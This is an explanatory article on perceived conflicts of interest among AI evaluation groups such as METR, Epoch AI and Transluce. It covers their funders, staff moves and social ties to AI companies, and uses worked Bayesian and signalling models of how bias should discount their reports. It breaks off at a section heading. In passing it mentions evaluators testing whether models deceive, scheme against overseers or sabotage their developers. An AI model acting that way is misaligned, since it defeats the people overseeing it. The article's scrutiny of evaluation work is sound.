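# Perceived conflicts of interest and the credibility of research on AI trends

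## The groups that track AI progress, who pays them, and what a conflict of interest is

Research on AI trends measures how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve and what dangers they may bring. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, do some of this research. A handful of small outside organisations do much of the rest. They write the tests, plot the trend lines and publish the forecasts that newspapers and legislators cite. Some also act as third-party evaluators, outsiders who test a company's models or check its safety claims.

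Few other people have the skill or access to do this work, so it matters a good deal whether the public can believe it. Some of the groups' donors own shares in AI companies, some of their staff used to work for those companies, and the groups need the companies' permission to study models that the public cannot yet use. Because of these ties, some critics think the groups go easy on the industry, while others think they exaggerate the dangers of AI. Both kinds of critics allege a conflict of interest, a term with a fairly settled meaning in medicine and a looser one in arguments about AI.

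### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account comes from medicine, where drug companies have long paid doctors and researchers. Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, drew on Thompson's work in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone.

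For a researcher who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model can do. Secondary interests might include a grant, a job the researcher hopes to get next year, continued permission to test the company's models, or a friendship with someone who built this one. The committee calls most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable, within limits. The risk arises when such an interest could sway a judgement call, and testing an AI model involves many such calls. The researcher decides how many attempts to allow the model, which failures to blame on a faulty test, and how alarming a result must be to go in the summary. A secondary interest may influence these decisions without the researcher noticing.

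People accused of a conflict often reply that money would never sway them. The committee says that outsiders can seldom establish what motivated a person, and that any serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. Others ask readers to judge the work and ignore the finances, which is difficult because most people who rely on professional work cannot judge it, those who can may get to it only after the damage has occurred, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. AI adds another difficulty, since outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model that the company has not released.

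Many policies distinguish actual conflicts from perceived ones, but the committee advised against this. The distinction suggests that a conflict is real only once someone has favoured the secondary interest, which is a different and more serious problem, such as misconduct. It also lets anyone allege a perceived conflict out of ignorance or hostility. Journalists still use the word "perceived". The definition in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* covers a "real or perceived" risk and includes ideological as well as financial interests.

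Records can show that a tie exists, but usually not whether it swayed a particular finding. A perceived conflict is therefore most usefully defined as a tie that a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would expect to influence a judgement, whether or not it does. METR, one of the main evaluators, asks its own staff nearly this question: if METR published every detail of a possible conflict, would a reasonable person outside METR have "materially less trust in the assessment"? The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes this passage against METR in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026).

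Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger relative to a person's income or an institution's budget, when the relationship is longer or closer, and when the person has more discretion. The harm is more serious when a bad judgement would affect more people, and less serious when independent reviewers can hold the person making it to account.

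Most policies concentrate on money. The committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting than ambition or friendship, only easier to count and therefore to regulate fairly. It also observed that medical companies influence researchers mainly through money, because they cannot hand out scientific prizes or other professional rewards. AI differs because a frontier company controls what is being studied. It decides who may test an unreleased model, see internal records and come back. For an evaluator whose reputation rests on that work, access can matter more than a fee.

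Career ties also matter, because the companies and the evaluators hire from the same small pool of specialists. Social ties are friendships, marriages and shared offices. Ideological ties are harder to classify. Many people in these groups openly say they took up the work because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If every conviction counts as a conflict, then everybody has one, and financial conflicts get less attention. Still, a shared conviction can shape which questions a group thinks worth asking, so someone who does not share it has some reason to ask what the group left out.

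### Seven groups that measure, test and forecast

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on course to lose control of their systems. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, in human working time. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to METR's *Why donate?* METR also examines the companies, and its researchers had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

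Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on the growth of AI, including the cost of training models and their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. It also writes its own benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems it developed for OpenAI.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or scheme against the people in charge of them. According to its own announcement, it left its charitable sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

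Transluce is a nonprofit that builds software for inspecting how AI systems behave. It also publishes evaluations of particular models and investigations of incidents.

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo is also on the board of directors of Apollo Research.

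The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate. It gathers forecasts on AI and other topics from subject experts and from people with good forecasting records.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, praises the testing done by the institute and its American counterpart.

### Who pays them directly

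METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models. Its budget has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collective of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. In August 2026, an entry in METR's *Updates* reported that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, which they may pay out over several years.

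METR does accept free tokens from the companies, in an amount it calls significant. Tokens are the units in which AI companies meter and sell the use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars is not independence. That is right as a matter of accounting, but METR, which raised $71 million in half a year, could probably pay for a good part of its use of public models. Even if it paid for every token, it would still need the companies' permission to use unreleased models.

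Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties that commission its work to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Accounting firms have a similar arrangement with the companies they audit, and a similar weakness, because the client can choose somebody else next year. But a fee for a defined piece of work is at least visible, and a reader knows which way it might bias the findings.

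According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last revised on 3 November 2026, 32% of the group's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. People who worked for two of the companies that Transluce might evaluate therefore supplied 38% of its income. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations, though its rules would allow them. The true share of money with an industry connection may be higher, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for an AI developer at the time of the gift. It would not count someone who had left Anthropic with a block of shares a few months before donating. Under its current rule, METR would have refused the whole 38%.

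Epoch AI is funded by donations and paid work. Its *Funders* itemises donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million in nine grants between June 2022 and October 2026, the last and largest of which was $22.7 million. The nine grants make up about 96% of the itemised donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch's clients and collaborators on paid work include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the investment firm Bridgewater, the British government and METR. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and that it charges at least as much as industry consultants so as not to subsidise its partners.

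Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. The reasoning is that gains would give it more money if AI booms, which is when its work would matter most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also means that a group that charts AI progress earns more when investors believe in that progress. The practical risk looks small because one research group's publications can hardly move the price of a large chip company. Still, an outsider could fairly hold the investment against Epoch. Transluce, by contrast, holds no equity in AI developers.

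Bak-Coleman counts the Forecasting Research Institute among the groups that depend on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need donors. METR lists the UK institute among its funders and works with it as a partner. Public funding removes the interests of shareholders, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has a secondary interest of its own.

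### The shareholders behind the donors

A group can refuse all money from an AI company and still depend on people whose wealth rises with that company's value. Coefficient Giving is the main example. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, and it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in the year to June 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

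Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and that day the *New York Times* reported that people expected his investment to be worth billions. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the article on the forum LessWrong. The grants that sustain Epoch come mostly from a couple who invested in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Epoch compares.

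Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is in a similar position. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to groups working on long-term risks. METR thanks the fund for its recommendations. Epoch lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and $646,000 from the fund in 2026.

Far more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put that at about $37.8 billion in March 2026. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the company's filing for its share sale and arrived at roughly double that figure. A month later, after the shares had begun trading, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary,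 revocable'*, put it at $112 billion. The pledge had not changed, but the company had become more valuable. Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so the money may never arrive. But employees are giving too, with a company match of up to three to one, and Transluce's accounts for 2025 show how such giving can affect a small evaluator.

The Next Web pointed out that if the budget for examining AI companies comes from shares in those companies, it shrinks when the shares fall, which may be when the case for scrutiny is strongest. This argument applies more to the coming wave of donations than to the grants made so far, since most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook.

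A donor who owned Anthropic shares and wanted them to rise might welcome favorable findings about Anthropic's safety work and, just as much, unfavorable ones about OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether warnings about AI in general would help that donor. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes danger seriously, so a frightened public might prefer it to its rivals, or might want to shut down all of them. An outsider can construct a motive for almost any result. This is why these ties damage trust so much, but it is also a reason for caution about concluding that a finding is false because of who funded it.

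Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic to promote safety. The newspaper added that he had said publicly, more than once, that Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too fast for society to control. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejected the perception that Coefficient leans towards one company, telling Smith, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger did not think that Coefficient had the same personal stakes as the rival companies' leaders, and pointed out that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of Coefficient's staff. Bak-Coleman expects another reply, that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer answers the worry about personal enrichment, but the size of the charity's future budget would still depend on the share price.

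### Careers, marriages and offices

Holden Karnofsky has ties to most parts of this network. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He led work there on the new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the risks of more powerful models. The February 2026 version recommends that AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic.

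Karnofsky then described the difficulty himself, in a post that Transformer quotes. He wrote that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. This is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic, because Karnofsky led the policy's development. The rule excludes reviewers who own Anthropic stock, but it is harder for any rule to exclude a reviewer whose friends own it and who hopes they will donate.

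Staff have also moved from companies to the groups that test them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists examples including Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate opinion, is listed as a contributor to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. People also move in the other direction, and METR disclosed that one person on its review of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

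Other job moves connect the evaluators with their funders and with one another. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and now heads the evaluator Guidelight. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, worked for years at Open Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that, as Gyges notes, received funding from Open Philanthropy. METR became a separate organisation in 2023.

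Personal ties are harder to document, but METR has acknowledged them. Gyges quotes its statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Accountants may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work under that standard. Accountancy is large enough that a firm with a conflict can hand the client to another, whereas METR, which has about 35 employees by the figure Gyges cites, belongs to a field where nearly everybody who can do the work knows everybody else.

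Former employees do not always favour their old company. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and has criticised it since. Some former employees may hold a grudge, and others may simply know things that made them leave.

### Bak-Coleman's map and what it can show

On 28 November 2026 Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of these relationships, covering the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. The Forum had issued an open letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, asking the companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman wanted to see whether the Forum itself would qualify. The full map links AI companies, charities, evaluators and the people who have moved among them, and cites primary sources for the connections. A simpler version shows only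 the billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. On Bak-Coleman's reading, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators that claim independence, and staff move among all of them.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called something like "Carboniferous Giving", and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept their verdict on oil drilling without further questions. The analogy captures how the network looks, but it fits the history less well. Coefficient was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and a donor who first worried about a danger and then bought into a company that promised to reduce it differs from an oil company that sets up a charity to defend its product. Members of the public who encounter the network today may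 not know the order of events, or may not think it matters.

Bak-Coleman says that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it, and he invites corrections. He also grants that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, do not fit the pattern. The funders confirm the map's main finding. Berger told Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood is a safety group that OpenAI brought in to analyse a security breach in July 2026, and Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger argues that governments move too slowly to do this work and that companies should not regulate themselves, so philanthropy has to pay for it in the meantime. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety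 and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

A map of ties doesn't show how much each one matters. The Institute of Medicine's questions help to judge that, and they reveal differences between groups that look alike on paper. Epoch has relied on one donor for a large share of its budget for more than four years, which counts against it. But much of its output consists of public data and estimates that other researchers can recalculate, which limits its discretion. METR has many donors and stricter rules about them. But its most consequential reports rest on confidential material that no outside reader can check. This gives its staff more discretion, so their friendships and job prospects matter more than the list of donors would suggest.

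METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations "in order to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement, saying that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Equity and income are easier to judge than operational dependence. METR and its critics would disagree about whether an evaluator is operationally dependent on a company if it needs the company's cooperation for each new assessment.

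The press also has financial ties. Transformer, which published much of the detail about Anthropic's donors, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its main funder.

Coefficient's grants draw opposite accusations. Industry critics who think safety fears are overblown attack it for paying people to raise them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has accused it of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic’s interests". Both accusations could be true, since a donor with Anthropic shares could pay for warnings about AI in general and still pass over the people who want Anthropic to stop. But the grants would look much the same if Coefficient's staff gave no thought to Anthropic and believed that testing models does more good than protest.

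## How far an interest should lower belief in a report: a worked calculation

Who paid for a claim doesn't affect whether it is true. If a report says AI is progressing fast, the actual rate of progress is the same whether the report comes from a group funded by Anthropic shareholders or from a disinterested university. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and concluding that a finding by METR or Epoch AI must be wrong because of the group's donors is an example.

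The objection is sound for arguments but weaker for testimony. When a group publishes its data and methods, a reader with the skill and time can repeat the work, and the donors' identity then adds nothing. A reader who cannot repeat the work is taking the group's word and has to ask how often that word would be wrong, which depends partly on the group's interests. Judges and officials are often in this position. An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, warns that courts and regulators have difficulty telling credible scholarship from industry-backed opinion. Such readers cannot ignore the source, so they need some idea of how much an interest should count.

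### The calculation

Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a group runs a test to find out which. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If progress is fast, the test comes out "fast" 80% of the time. If progress is slow, bad luck or a flaw in the test makes it come out "fast" 10% of the time. The group has an interest in the answer "fast". With probability b it reports "fast" whatever the test shows, and otherwise it reports the result faithfully. This bias can be anything from fraud to unconsciously favoring "fast" in close calls.

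A report is evidence for a claim to the extent that the report is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, a reader should multiply their prior odds on the claim by this ratio.

If progress is fast, a "fast" report can come about in two ways. Either the group was going to report "fast" anyway, or it reported faithfully and the test came out "fast". The total probability is b + 0.8(1 − b). If progress is slow, the same reasoning gives b + 0.1(1 − b). The likelihood ratio of a "fast" report is therefore

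(b + 0.8(1 − b)) / (b + 0.1(1 − b)).

When b is 0, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. A reader who started at even odds moves to 8 to 1, which is an 89% belief that progress is fast. When b is 0.3, the ratio is 0.86 / 0.37, or about 2.3, and the same reader reaches only 70%. A skeptic who started at 10% would move to 47% after a report from an unbiased group and to 21% after the same report from the biased one.

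| b | Likelihood ratio of a "fast" report | Belief in fast progress after it, from even odds | Likelihood ratio of a "slow" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 89% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 81% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | no such reports |

Raising b from 0 to 0.1 nearly halves the ratio. False alarms almost double, from 10% to 19%, because the unbiased test gives so few of them, while correct "fast" reports rise only from 80% to 82%.

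The ratio never falls below 1, however. A "fast" report from a completely biased group is worthless, but it isn't evidence that progress is slow. Someone who becomes more confident that progress is slow because an interested group reported rapid progress commits the genetic fallacy.

The formula comes from medical statistics. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) defines bias as the share of analyses that would not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. Writing b for that share gives the expression above. The paper lists financial interests, commitment to a theory, and commitment to one's own earlier results among the things that may increase bias.

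Bias also limits how far a report can raise belief, however good the test is. With a perfect test, which comes out "fast" when progress is fast and never otherwise, the ratio is 1 / b. At b = 0.3 that is 3.3, which takes a reader from even odds to only 77%. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that a model of this kind severely reduces the value of all evidence, so that no study can offer more than modest support, and that the argument is partly circular. In his reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) denied having claimed that no study could be convincing, and treated the ceiling as a useful feature of the model. Both points apply to AI. The ceiling is real if the bias is real, but a critic who picks b = 0.3 and then concludes that the evidence is weak is mostly restating his own assumption.

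### Findings against interest

A "slow" report can come only from a group that reported faithfully, since bias in this model always produces "fast". The probability of a "slow" report is 0.2(1 − b) if progress is fast and 0.9(1 − b) if progress is slow. The (1 − b) cancels, leaving a ratio of 0.22 for any b below 1. Starting from even odds, the report lowers belief in fast progress to 18%, whether or not the group has an interest. The corrected table in Ioannidis (2022) has the same factor in both of its entries for negative results.

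This is why findings that go against a researcher's own interest persuade people. Courts use similar reasoning when they admit second-hand statements that were damaging to the person who made them.

Actual readers follow the principle only in part. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and members of the American public about invented research findings. In one scenario, a study of a ride-sharing company turned out to rely on private industry data. Respondents cut their trust by 27% if the result favored the industry and by 13% if it did not. The model correctly predicts a larger cut for the favorable result, but it predicts no cut for the other. Respondents may have doubted data that nobody else could inspect, whichever way the result went.

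How much a finding against a group's interest should raise trust in its other reports depends on whether the group tilts all its reports or only some. Suppose that it either always tilts them or never does, and b is the reader's probability that it always does. Then a single "slow" report shows that it never does, and its later "fast" reports deserve the full ratio of 8. But if the group tilts only some reports, the "slow" report shows only that it didn't tilt that one. A group could even publish a minor unwelcome result to win belief for a major welcome one. METR's defenders cite results that cut against its supposed interest, but critics can accept those results without trusting the rest.

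### When nobody knows which way the bias runs

The principle needs agreement about what the interest is, and for AI there is often none. Some critics think evaluators exaggerate progress to attract donations from people who fear AI, and others think they play it down to please companies that want to avoid regulation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 15% chance that the group will report "fast" regardless and a 15% chance that it will report "slow" regardless. The ratio for a "fast" report is then

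(0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.15 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.71 / 0.22, or about 3.2.

For a "slow" report, the likelihood ratio is 0.29 / 0.78, or about 0.37. Starting from even odds, belief in fast progress rises to 76% after a "fast" report or falls to 27% after a "slow" one. Both kinds of report become weaker evidence, and neither counts as a finding against interest.

Two readers who suspect the same amount of bias in opposite directions will respond differently to the same report. If both put the bias at 0.3, the one who suspects exaggeration gives a "fast" report a ratio of 2.3, while the one who suspects understatement treats it as a finding against interest and gives it 8. Neither is reasoning badly. They disagree about the group, and more reports of the same kind will not quickly resolve that.

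### Several groups with one source of bias

A finding is more likely to be true when several groups replicate it, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed. How much more likely depends on whether the groups' errors are independent.

Suppose two groups both report "fast", and each has b = 0.3. If their biases are independent, the ratios multiply, 2.3 times 2.3, to give about 5.4. From even odds the reader reaches 84%. Now suppose that one cause tilts either both groups or neither. A shared funder could do this, and Coefficient Giving and a few other donors support much of this field. With probability 0.3 both groups report "fast" regardless. With probability 0.7 both report faithfully, and then two tests come out "fast" 64% of the time if progress is fast and 1% of the time if it is slow. The ratio is

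(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.748 / 0.307, or about 2.4.

The reader reaches 71%, against 70% after one report. The second report has added almost nothing.

A third "fast" report lowers the ratio slightly, to 2.2. Even if progress is fast, three faithful tests all come out "fast" only about half the time, so unanimity begins to suggest the shared bias. If the third group reports "slow" instead, the ratio rises to 14 and belief to 93%, because the dissent rules out the shared bias and the first two reports then count in full. This assumes that the shared bias always makes every group report "fast", which is too strong an assumption for any real funder. Still, the calculation shows why some disagreement among evaluators with the same donors can make their majority view more believable.

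Ioannidis described the extreme case, a field with nothing true to discover. Every effect reported in such a field measures the researchers' shared bias, and the most biased work produces the strongest effects. AI progress is not such a field, since anyone can use the models and see that they have improved. But the point is relevant to quantities that only a few connected groups estimate, such as the chance that a model would sabotage its developer.

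A second opinion is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a group with different donors, recruits and convictions, even if that group is no less biased. A British government tester may have its own reasons to please AI companies. Its agreement with a group that Coefficient funds would still be stronger evidence than agreement from another Coefficient grantee, as long as the tester's bias and the group's bias have different causes.

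### Where a value for b could come from

The calculation so far depends on b, which a list of funders doesn't provide. A tie that any outsider would find suspicious can exist without detectable bias. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) compared film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp. and Time Warner with reviews elsewhere, and found no evidence that critics favored films from their owner's studio. Newspaper reviewers risk their reputations every week, and moviegoers can see the films for themselves. An evaluator working from confidential records faces less of this scrutiny.

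Comparing many reports from tied and untied researchers is a better way to estimate b. Barrios and colleagues did this with data from Fabo and colleagues (2021) on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee as an author found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. Barrios and colleagues set the bias at 0.5, the difference between the two shares.

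They also allowed for the possibility that readers expect a conflict before anyone tells them of it, which the simple calculation leaves out. If 60% of papers on a subject have conflicted authors, a sensible reader already trusts all of them a bit less. On their figures, learning that a particular paper is conflicted should cut trust by a further 16%. Compared with a paper known to be free of conflicts, the same formula gives a cut of about a third. So the discount that a reader applies on hearing of a tie can understate the tie's full effect on trust, especially in a field where everyone assumes that everyone has one. The ProMarket article accepts the logic of such a discount but questions its assumptions, starting with the expected frequency of conflicts.

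The estimate of 0.5 is also weak because it attributes the whole gap to bias, though central bank economists might have better data or study episodes in which the policy worked. Such comparisons are even harder in research on AI trends, because only a handful of groups can test any given unreleased model. Most arguments about whether to believe an evaluator are about the value of b, and there is very little data on it.

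### What an interested speaker can still convey

The calculation treats bias as a random event with a fixed probability. Economists have also studied speakers who choose their words to get what they want, and readers who know this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into two groups, one in which speakers can say anything and one in which they can withhold facts but not lie.

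The basic result in the first family comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an expert knows something the reader doesn't, sends a message the reader cannot check, and has a stake in what the reader does next. As an invented example, suppose the expert knows a figure for AI progress that, as far as the reader knows, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The expert wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high, and the reader knows this.

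The expert cannot credibly report exact figures here. If the reader believed them, an expert who knew the figure was 40 would report 50. A reader who expected this would subtract 10, so the expert would report 60, and so on until the reports were uninformative.

But the expert can credibly report a broad band. Let "low" mean 0 to 30 and "high" mean 30 to 100, so that the reader's best estimate is 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". An expert who knows the figure is 25 would like the reader to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the expert truthfully reports "low". The boundary is 30 because an expert who knows the figure is exactly 30 would like the reader to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the expert's bias is 5 points, up to three bands are possible, and if it is 2 points, up to five. At 25 points or more, the reader can learn nothing from the report.

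Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this banded form in every equilibrium, meaning every arrangement in which neither side would gain by acting differently. They also showed that, in the most informative equilibrium, the reader does better the closer the two sides' interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the 1982 proof that banded equilibria exist, but corrected the proof and confirmed the theorem.

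When outsiders cannot check an evaluator's judgement, such as a verdict on a company's confidential safety records, a skeptic can reasonably give some weight to whether the evaluator calls a risk "high" or "low" but none to a finer grading such as "low but not negligible". A reader who shares the evaluator's aims can use the finer grading too. Two people can therefore reasonably learn different amounts from the same sentence.

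### Why silence counts as bad news

The second family of models covers facts that others can verify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

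Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not falsify it. A buyer who can detect that the salesman is withholding something assumes the worst, so the salesman discloses everything.

By this reasoning, if an evaluator could easily state that the company made no changes to its report but doesn't, readers have some reason to think the company did make changes. The same goes for a research group that won't name its donors. This kind of silence can lower belief, whereas a biased report at worst leaves it unchanged.

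The conclusion holds only if the reader knows that the group has the information and is free to share it. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to reveal good news or bad, so its silence means little. A group may also avoid gathering the information. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) notes earlier work in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Similarly, an AI company that declines to run a test has no result to conceal.

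Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesman then presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Most people encounter AI research this way, as a headline figure or a single chart.

Jin and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their experiment, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, without being able to lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accurate guesses, and the player who knew the number earned more when the guess was high. In theory, players should withhold only a 1. Players revealed nearly all the highest numbers, but some withheld middling ones and earned more by doing so, because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Guessers improved when they learned the true number immediately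 after every round, and much more slowly when they saw only overall results. Readers of AI safety reports are in a worse position than either group of guessers, since they rarely learn what an evaluator left out.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Selective publication can mislead even when b is zero. Suppose a group never misreports a result but runs five tests and, if any come out "fast", publishes one of those. When progress is slow, at least one of the five tests comes out "fast" 41% of the time. The published result then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 instead of 8, which makes it about as weak as a report from the group with b = 0.3. Ioannidis counts selective reporting as a form of bias, so readers could include it in b, but only if they knew how many tests the group ran.

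The choice of question is harder to capture in a calculation. A group can accurately report AI's progress on coding tasks, where it has been fast, or on physical work, where it has been slower. Readers go wrong when they take the answer to one question as the answer to another, and an interested party can exploit this without altering any results. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked emails in which Uber staff discussed giving an academic access to company data. Some worried about losing editorial control, and a senior colleague reassured them that Uber would help frame the study and "we also decide what data we share with him". Evaluators who depend on a company for access to its models and records are open to the same kind of influence.

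Dividing AI progress into fast and slow is crude. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces Ioannidis's framework to the way doctors interpret diagnostic tests, where a patient either has the disease or does not. AI progress comes in degrees, and a group with an interest is more likely to shift an estimate from six months to five than to reverse it. The reader then has to decide how far to adjust the estimate, which a yes-or-no ratio does not show.

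Finally, the calculation assumes a reader who wants only to be right, but anyone free to choose b can keep the opinion they started with. At b = 0.9, a "fast" report has a ratio of 1.08 and can be ignored, so a person who dislikes a group's findings has a motive to overestimate the influence of its funding. Experts are similarly lenient toward colleagues in their own field. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists who specialize in competition between firms cut their trust by 23% on learning that a supermarket merger paper's author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private defendant, while finance economists cut theirs by 39%. When the conflict concerned a trading strategy, the finance economists cut their trust by less than the competition economists did.

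Readers' preferences can also change what experts tell them. Chung and Harbaugh found that even experts known to be unbiased pander by recommending what the decision maker already favors, and that decision makers discount the advice as a result. An evaluator with no financial ties might slant a report toward what its audience of worried donors or impatient officials already believes.

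## Experiments and surveys on belief in funded research

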